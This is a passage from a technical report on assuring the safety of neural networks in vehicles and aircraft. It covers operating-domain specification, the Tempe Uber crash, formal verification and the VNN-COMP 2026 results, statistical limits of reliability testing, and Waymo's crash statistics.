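where $P_i$ is the target share of bin $i$ and $Q_i$ is its share in the data. A result of zero means that the two distributions match. The altitude data scored 1.04, and Stefani and colleagues count anything from 0.5 upwards as a fail. A different measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good".

The choice of measure can also matter in the opposite direction. Suppose the braking function will have 75 percent of its encounters by day and 25 percent at night, but 95 percent of the images come from daytime. The divergence is

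$$0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.95} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.05} \approx 0.23$$

which is "moderate" on the same scale. Cramér's V is 0.46, a fail. EASA's guidance requires evidence of representativeness but sets no threshold, so the scales are the researchers' own proposals. Their target distributions also came from expert judgement, and nobody had collected the data with representativeness in mind, so the failed score does not count against the collision-avoidance system itself. The method has another limit, which is that it compares one parameter at a time. A data set could have the right share of night and the right share of rain without containing a single rainy night.

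Wrong labels distort the measurement itself. If annotators overlook 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, mostly distant figures in the dark, a network that misses the same 100 people and finds all the others gets a perfect score. A better network that also finds those 100 has them counted against it as false alarms. The descriptions of the conditions can be wrong too. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which sets out a way to plan driving data sets, considers adding weather and map information from outside services, but warns that it may be less accurate than information from the recordings.

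For some functions, the correct label depends on what would have happened if the system had acted differently. If a monitor makes a car brake and the car doesn't crash, somebody has to work out whether it would have crashed without braking. Salako and Muhammad describe how researchers simulate that alternative, but their own calculations assume that the resulting labels are correct.

### The Tempe crash

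On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the car's software had done. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
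|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and unknown | switching between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

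The car's perception failed, since it never recognised her as a pedestrian, but several design decisions turned that error into a collision. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. The designers had also not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a path only from a person's observed speed, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit.

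The car first detected her from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, early enough to stop. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 28 metres, plus some distance for the brakes to build up force. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have detected an object moving steadily towards the car's lane, however it classified that object.

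The crash was therefore more a failure of specification and design than of recognition, although better recognition might also have prevented it. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, attributes even the wrong classifications to the absence of a crosswalk, whereas the final report treats recognition and path prediction as separate limitations. Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software, which recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The newer software changed both recognition and path prediction, so the replay cannot show how much each contributed.

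The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she was streaming a television programme on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors.

Uber's cars had travelled the same route about 50,000 times, but this had not closed the gap in the specification. Operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. The operating conditions for the tests included city streets and darkness, so the crash happened inside the ODD. The grid of 1,200 cells would not have exposed the problem either, because it has no entry for where a person crosses. It would cover a person pushing a bicycle only if somebody had included one among the ten kinds of pedestrian.

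### Recent methods for deriving operating conditions

Werner and colleagues at DLR offer a more systematic way to find missing conditions. In their framework, developers first describe the users, their tasks and typical situations. They then define the operating conditions of the whole system, break its work down into functions, and identify which functions use a neural network. Next they write a separate ODD for each network, which records each parameter's range, source and expected distribution. Finally, they use that ODD to choose the network's inputs and design.

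The researchers tried the framework on a collision-avoidance system. For the network that gives horizontal advice, they identified 16 attributes, compared with six in an earlier ODD for the same task. One addition was the type of the other aircraft. Without it, the data could include helicopters even though the designers had only aeroplanes in mind. Another was how quickly the pilot's own aircraft can turn, since the network might otherwise recommend a turn that the aircraft cannot make in time.

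The framework's developers judged that it fully met 8 of the 11 EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three. That assessment measures agreement with the guidance, and they did not test whether the longer ODD made the network safer. They also left most of the distributions blank until somebody collects data, and checking the same data against those distributions later would be circular. The table cannot express a condition that links several parameters, and collision avoidance is a fairly easy case because a few numbers describe it. Still, the method lets reviewers see the assumptions, such as a pilot reaction time of zero seconds, which no reviewer should accept for a real aircraft.

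Christensen and colleagues work in the opposite direction and derive the ODD from data. Each recorded situation $x_i$ receives a function $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them into

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

and counts a new situation as inside the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a chosen threshold. If two recorded situations give a new one the values 0.6 and 0.5, for instance, the result is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Where developers have examples from outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby functions until it excludes them.

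This method captures relations between parameters that experts would struggle to write down. If the recordings contain high speeds only in dry weather, high speed in rain falls outside the ODD. But somebody still has to choose the parameters, and the recorded conditions may differ from those the system will meet. The method is better suited to stating the limits of existing evidence than to deciding what evidence a car needs. It is also unclear whether regulators would accept it. Werner and colleagues could not tell from EASA's guidance whether developers may base an ODD on collected data, and assumed that this is not allowed.

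### What evidence a standard would have to demand

A standard cannot require a complete specification of "pedestrian", but it can require developers to justify what they left out. For each condition missing from the ODD, they should give evidence that it has no effect or explain how the system will avoid it. Outside reviewers should compare the list of conditions with accident records and other developers' data. Developers should also have to record situations the specification does not cover and revise it in response. At Tempe, the operators' encounters with people crossing away from crosswalks would have triggered such a revision.

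Performance targets should have an argument that connects them to the hazard, and separate limits for misses and false alarms in each important set of conditions. For the data, the standard would have to name the measures of completeness and representativeness and set thresholds for each integrity level. Otherwise developers could choose whichever measure their data passes. According to Hodge and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify and quantify it.

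Label accuracy needs its own evidence, for example from a second team that relabels a sample without seeing the first team's labels. If one label in 100 is wrong, the test set cannot support a claim that the network misses only one pedestrian in 10,000.

A common standard could require all of this in every industry, but it could not itself list the operating conditions. Werner and colleagues consider a single list for all domains infeasible, and they think even a list for all uses of AI in aviation would be a significant challenge. The common standard would have to define how developers justify and measure their choices, and linked documents would list the conditions for cars, aircraft or medical devices.

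## Proving that a network has a property

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network meets a requirement if they can write the requirement exactly, which they cannot do for "detect every pedestrian". Formal verification is mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested.

### The verification query

A query consists of a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs. The property holds if

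$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

A program called a verifier tries to prove this or to find a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. If it runs out of time, the engineers still don't know whether the property holds.

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that imitates a car's adaptive cruise control. Its inputs are the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and its output is an acceleration. The set $X$ allows speeds from 0 to 50, relative speeds from −50 to 50 and distances from 0 to 150. The set $Y$ contains accelerations from −3 to 1, the limits of the production controller.

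The robustness requirement for pedestrian images was a special case of the same query, known as local robustness. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define a network as robust around a known input $\hat{x}$ if, for every $x$,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x) - f(\hat{x})\| \le \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small constants. For a network that labels images, the usual version requires the label to stay the same. Even a small picture has far too many slightly altered versions to test one by one, but a single proof can cover them all.

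### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both lie between −1 and 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The task is to prove that $y$ is never more than 3. The simplest method follows the smallest and largest possible values through the network. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to prove that $y$ is never more than 3. The unit $h_1$ can reach 2 only when $x_2$ is 1, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. The method doesn't account for this because it calculates each unit's range separately.

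A verifier can prove that a network has a property by splitting the problem into cases. Each unit either passes on the weighted sum of its inputs or outputs zero. Each case specifies which of the two every unit does, so within that case the network is a simple linear formula.

| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $y$ | Largest $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| 0 or more | below 0 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
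| below 0 | 0 or more | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| below 0 | below 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the property holds.

There is also a method between these two. For any $z$ between −2 and 2, $\max(0, z)$ is never above the straight line $z/2 + 1$. Applying this bound to both units gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

which is just enough, without any splitting. It would not be enough to prove that $y$ is at most 2.5. For that, a verifier can split on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. If the sum is negative, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 2, so only the other half needs a second split. The proof then takes three cases instead of four. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best verifiers combine linear bounds with this kind of selective splitting, known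 as branch and bound.

### Why a proof can take so long

Each additional unit can double the number of cases, because it may be on or off in each existing case. With 300 units there are up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Good methods skip most of these, but there is a theoretical reason to expect every method to be too slow on some networks. Verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, as Tran and Xiang (2020) note in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. One set of queries in the competition encodes logic puzzles with true-or-false variables as networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle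 has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

This result is about the worst case. If $x_1$ in the worked example lies between 0.5 and 1, and $x_2$ between −0.5 and 0.5, neither sum can be negative. Both units are always on, so $y$ equals $2x_1$ and neither unit has to be split into cases. The smaller the set $X$, the more units are fixed in this way, so researchers can often prove robustness to tiny changes even for very large networks.

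### The ACAS Xu networks

In the best-known early study, from 2017, Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in the ACAS X family. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft. It chooses among five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". A proof can cover situations that fall between the entries of the original table, which would be missed by comparing the network with every entry.

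The engineers who designed the system wrote the properties. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The inputs have a physical meaning, so the engineers could write this property as a range for each input and a condition on the output.

Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It stores each unit as two variables, one for the sum before the maximum and one for the output after it, and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only if repeated corrections fail.

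The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The competition still uses these networks, testing ten properties with 186 queries. In 2026 each verifier had 116 seconds per query, and three of them solved all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample, a situation in which the network broke the rule, in the other 47. Engineers would have to work out whether each of those situations could occur in flight.

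### The 2026 competition

Thirteen verifiers took part in VNN-COMP 2026, up from seven in the previous year's results. The main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. These were grouped into 24 sets, compared with the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 queries, or 94 percent, by proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. A deliberately simple verifier, which one of the organisers entered as a baseline, solved 46 percent.

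The winner's results on six of the sets show how much the difficulty varies.

| Networks | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Distance estimation from generated images, up to 68 million parameters | 8 | 12 | 1 |
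| Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was not difficult, although some of its queries changed only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are hard to bound tightly. Their designers had also removed the easy queries, so the percentage solved depends a good deal on who chose the queries.

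The object detector comes closest to the braking function. For each image, the verifier has to prove that the network still finds the same object with enough confidence after any small change to the pixels. Solving 66 of 72 such queries is impressive, but the designers had replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network, and a car's camera produces far larger images. The traffic sign results are more worrying, because no verifier proved a single robustness query about any of the three networks, even though two of them label more than 95 percent of German signs correctly.

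Developers can also train networks so that robustness is easier to prove. One network trained this way labels 83.5 percent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. The winning verifier could prove for only 66 percent of the photographs that the label is correct and stays correct when each brightness value changes by up to two levels. Another 6.6 percent remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

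Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, and for safety a false proof is much worse than no proof. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes largely to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. The winner gave one, in a set designed to contain counterexamples that the usual search methods miss.

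The true number of false proofs may be higher. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. SobolBox, which estimates a network's range of outputs from samples, received full marks on two sets even though its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, where the winner managed 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the designers of the set had already removed images with easily found counterexamples.

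An assessor would not have to trust a verifier if it also supplied a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. Marabou, a verifier described by Cordeiro and colleagues, does this. Its built-in checker uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Another checker uses exact arithmetic but is slower. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs in the long term. The proofs may soon matter more, because verifiers have become quicker to write. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it came second in the main track, with 3,108 queries solved and no wrong answers.

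### Proving the network and the physical system together

All of these queries are about a single pass through a network. In a control system, the network's output moves the car, which changes the next input, and a series of outputs that each look reasonable can still end in a crash. Closed-loop verification adds a model $g$ of the physical system. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, then

$$s_{t+1} = g\big(s_t,\, f(s_t)\big)$$

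and the aim is to prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Most automatic tools calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each set is a little too large, for the same reason that the first bound in the worked example was 4 instead of 2, and the excess grows with every step, so the guarantees usually cover only a limited time. The test problems are also small. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a cart, a car described by four variables and an aircraft described by six. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a verifier called CLIPPER, which solved more of a standard set of closed-loop problems than the best earlier tools that work in discrete time steps. The open challenges listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still include scale and the limited range of properties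 that engineers can express.

Daggitt and colleagues avoid the time limit by dividing the proof in two, and their car in a crosswind is simple enough to follow in full. Let $p_t$ be the car's distance from the centre of the road at step $t$. Without steering or a change in the wind, the car would move as far sideways in the next step as it did in the last one, so

$$p_{t+1} = 2p_t - p_{t-1} + u_t + w_{t+1}$$

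where $u_t$ is the network's change to the car's velocity and $w_{t+1}$ is the change in the wind, which is at most 1 in either direction. The network does not know the exact position. It receives readings $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$, each of which may be wrong by up to 0.25. A perfect controller with perfect sensors would choose $u_t = -2p_t + p_{t-1}$ and cancel the car's movement entirely. The network only has to come close to this:

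$$|f(r_t, r_{t-1}) + 2r_t - r_{t-1}| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |r_t| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |r_{t-1}| \le 3.25$$

This is an ordinary query with two inputs, which a verifier can prove, and the rest of the proof is arithmetic. The car's next position is less than 3 units from the centre, because the network's inaccuracy contributes less than 1.25, the sensor errors at most $2 \times 0.25 + 0.25$, and the wind at most 1. The next reading is therefore less than 3.25 from zero, so the network's property applies again at the following step and at every step after that. This proves that a car that starts at rest in the middle of the road always stays less than 3 units from the centre.

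The researchers confirmed the argument in four proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. They then used the same approach to prove that a medical device with a neural controller, modelled in continuous time, is safe for an unlimited period. They believe this is the first such result in a general-purpose proof assistant.

The method depends on finding the right condition on the network, which is much harder when the input is a camera image, because a physical model would then have to include what the camera sees. Some researchers train a second network to generate the images, as in the distance estimation queries in the table. The generator produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, using four further numbers to vary the surroundings, and the original network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen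 distance. This replaces thousands of pixels with five numbers, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

### From a proved property to a safe system

A manufacturer with a valid proof still has to show that it applies to the real car. One problem is that the property itself may be wrong. For example, Demarchi and colleagues' formula for their cruise control network allows accelerations from −3 to 1, but their explanation of it gives the range as −1 to 3. A verifier can prove whichever version the engineers enter, if it is true of the network, but can't detect that they meant the other. A controller that accelerates hard and barely brakes would satisfy the second version.

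A correct property may also cover very little. One set of queries in the competition is about a robot's camera that moves slightly while the network identifies an object. The winner proved 93 of the 100 queries, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of local robustness also covers only images close to the one tested. Proofs for 1,000 test images guarantee nothing about the next image from a car's camera, so the manufacturer still needs an estimate of how often the network fails.

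The physical model may also be inaccurate. The proof for the car in the crosswind assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. If a dirty sensor is sometimes wrong by 0.5, the same calculation gives $1.25 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.75$ instead of 3. The readings could then exceed 3.25, where the network's property no longer applies, so the proof fails. Daggitt and colleagues also model the car as moving in separate steps for simplicity, and acknowledge that continuous equations would describe its motion better.

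The software around the network can cause a similar problem. It converts measurements into the network's inputs and converts the outputs back. If it supplies a car's speed in kilometres per hour to a network trained on metres per second, every proof about the network remains valid, but the car is still dangerous. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference between the network's numbers and what they represent the embedding gap, and found only one tool designed to address it.

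Finally, the arithmetic in the car may differ from the arithmetic in the proof. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round after each operation. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because the computer rounds $10^8 + 1$ to $10^8$. The same sum in a different order, $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$, gives 1. The usual file format for networks does not fix the order of operations, and some software chooses between algorithms while running. A network's outputs can therefore change slightly from one computer to another even if its parameters stay the same.

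The rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can matter. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs that break a proved property when a real computer does the calculation. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

Manufacturers have some ways to deal with this. A few verifiers, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, account for rounding. Networks that use whole numbers avoid part of the problem but need different verification methods. Engineers could prove a stricter property than they need, for instance that $y$ is at most 2.9 instead of 3, but they would have to show that rounding never raises $y$ by more than 0.1. Checking the code that runs in the car would be the most direct solution, but software verifiers don't work well on programs this large.

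### Common file formats and ISO/IEC 24029-2

An assessor can repeat a manufacturer's proof with a different verifier only if both programs interpret the query in the same way. Most verifiers now accept networks in a format called ONNX and properties in one called VNN-LIB. The first version of VNN-LIB did not define exactly what a file meant, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted. It could describe only one network at a time, and it was long-winded. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

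Version 2.0 (*VNN-LIB 2.0*, Daggitt 2026) corrects much of this. It has a formal grammar and a precise meaning, and can express properties that involve several networks, such as whether two networks agree. Every set of queries in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in the new version, and the verifiers could read most of them. The organisers hope to use only the new version in 2027.

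ONNX is further from a precise definition. Its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. VNN-LIB 2.0 avoids depending on any particular version of ONNX by listing the minimum information it requires about a network. That makes the query precise, but somebody still has to define the network's calculations. A working group is preparing a version of ONNX for safety-related systems, which Cordeiro and colleagues described in 2025 as "still embryonic".

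ISO/IEC also has an International Standard on the subject, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Its second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. It covers robustness in any kind of application, not just safety functions.

The standard describes four kinds of property. Stability means the output stays the same when the input changes within a stated domain, and sensitivity measures how much the output varies. Relevance concerns which inputs influence the result most, for example whether a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels. Reachability covers closed-loop behaviour, such as whether an aircraft can enter a collision state.

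Parts of the standard are binding on anyone who claims to follow it. Developers must define the domain through clear attributes. To prove that a network handles noisy inputs, they must express a stability property. For each stability criterion, they must state the inputs and outputs it covers and the property they expect. If they use such criteria to compare two networks, both networks must perform the same task, and the criteria must cover the same domain and prove the same objective. The standard also includes guidance for design, testing, deployment and operation.

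These rules would make robustness claims easier to compare, and an assessor could reject any claim that does not state its domain. But developers choose the domain and the thresholds, so the maker of the braking function could meet the requirements for a stability criterion by proving stability for changes of one brightness level around ten daytime images and documenting everything correctly. ISO/IEC acknowledge that a local proof does not extend to other samples, and present formal methods as a complement to statistical testing.

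## Estimating how often a network fails

The maker of the braking function has to show with sufficient test data that the network's failure rate is low enough for the function's integrity level.

### From an integrity level to a failure rate

IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures at each safety integrity level (SIL). A function that operates continuously at SIL 1 must have less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or $10^{-5}$ per hour. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the limit at SIL 4 is $10^{-8}$ per hour. For functions needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 instead limits how often they fail when needed. At SIL 2, for instance, they must fail less than one time in 100. In aviation, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

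The choice of unit matters a great deal for the braking function. Suppose the hazard analysis allows one dangerous failure in a million hours, and the car meets an emergency that requires automatic braking once in 10,000 hours. The network may then miss one emergency in 100, since $10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}$. A false alarm can happen at any moment, so dangerous false alarms have to stay below one in a million hours, during which the network processes 108 billion images at thirty a second.

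### The rule of three

Suppose a network has the same probability $p$ of failing in each of $n$ independent trials. The probability that it never fails is $(1-p)^n$. If testers see no failures, they can rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a result unlikely, and the usual threshold for "unlikely" is 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

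The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. The result is known as the rule of three, and it says that $n$ trials without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of about $3/n$ on $p$. To show that the network misses at most one emergency in 100, its maker needs 300 emergencies without a miss. A network with a higher miss rate would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time, but passing does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this particular network meets the target.

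For a rate per hour, the same rule requires three divided by the rate.

| Limit per hour | Level | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 cars driving non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| $10^{-6}$ | SIL 2 | 3 million | 4 months |
| $10^{-7}$ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-8}$ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | catastrophic failure in aviation | 3 billion | 340 years |

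A single vehicle would need about 340,000 years to complete the testing in the last row. The figures are also minimums because they assume no failures. One failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

The classic account of this problem comes from two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They wrote about conventional software, which either handles a given input correctly or does not. Its failures still arrive at random, because the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order. If a program receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

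$$1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Kpt}$$

Their example is a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no higher than $10^{-9}$, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. With ten inputs a second, $p$ can be no higher than $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$. A system that only just met this requirement would run for an average of about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

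Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the test. Reliability growth models use the failures found so far to predict how reliable a program will be after further corrections. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps with slow systems. For a system that receives one input a day, the test could be finished in 1.3 years if each input took a tenth of a second to test. This helps less with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second, and testers also have to work out whether each answer is right. Running several separately written programs in parallel helps only to the extent that they fail independently, which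 nobody can demonstrate at such low failure rates.

The argument applies only to very low failure rates. A few hundred thousand hours of testing is expensive but possible. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

### How many miles a self-driving car needs

Self-driving cars have an easier target, because people usually compare them with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars would have to drive to meet it in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

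Real cars will have fatal crashes, and estimating how often takes far more data than ruling out a high rate. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence, researchers would have to observe $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. It would take ten times as long if the cars were ten times safer. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, but the same precision would still take about 125 million miles.

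When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project had covered 1.3 million miles. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including about 51 million from April through June. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in 16 months, but 8.8 billion would take 43 years.

### What robotaxi data shows

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever caused them, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

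| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That count is small, but its 95 percent interval extends only to about 9, so chance cannot explain the difference. Waymo's cars were also in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

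Some of the difference depends on how Waymo calculates the crash rates for human drivers. For example, it adjusts the human rate of injury crashes upward because people fail to report about 32 percent of them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 percent. Waymo's September 2026 statement that at least 841 people avoided injuries depends on the same adjustment.

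*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion from older data, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the sort that people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The first figure was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but Waymo had 4 percent more of these crashes in Austin, where there was little data. The researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported, and they counted only 22 percent of the 736 they examined from all companies. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

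Short driving records show very little about how often a network fails. In July 2026, a Tesla executive reported no notable incidents in 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles. According to Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents*, a human driver would have a 35 percent chance of the same result.

Even Waymo had driven too few miles by March 2026 to show a statistically significant difference from human drivers on fatal crashes alone, as the company explained with its figures to that date. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 95 percent threshold for significance. With one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles to reach it.

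The safety researcher Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. Car age does not seem to explain much of the difference. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built from 2018 to 2021. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles they drive.

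These figures describe a whole service, which is a more basic problem for a standard. Waymo's cars combine several kinds of sensor with neural networks and other software, keep to speed limits, and can ask remote staff for help. So a low crash rate does not show how often any one network fails, and another manufacturer could not rely on it for a different car. At an average of 25 mph, 271 million miles is also only about 11 million hours. Even if the cars had never failed, the upper bound on their failure rate would be $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which satisfies the limit for SIL 2 but not for SIL 3.

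### Independent trials, matching conditions and an unchanged system

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions tend to fail for networks.

Consecutive camera images are almost identical, so they are not independent. Suppose the braking network finds the pedestrian in all 30,000 images of a test. If each image counts as a separate trial, the upper bound on its miss rate is one in 10,000. But if the images come from 500 people, each filmed for two seconds, there are only about 500 separate trials and the bound is one in 167. Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best" even when they count each decision of a safety monitor as one trial, and they recommend checking how much the conclusion changes without that assumption.

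Test results also apply only to conditions like those tested. If one encounter in 1,000 involves something the test never included, and the network always fails on it, the real failure rate is at least one in 1,000, however many tests the network passes. Any performance guarantee therefore requires checking that inputs fit the expected distribution, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of EASA and the avionics company Daedalean. Waymo's comparison covers city streets without appreciable snow and excludes freeways. It adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Analysts have raised a related concern, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

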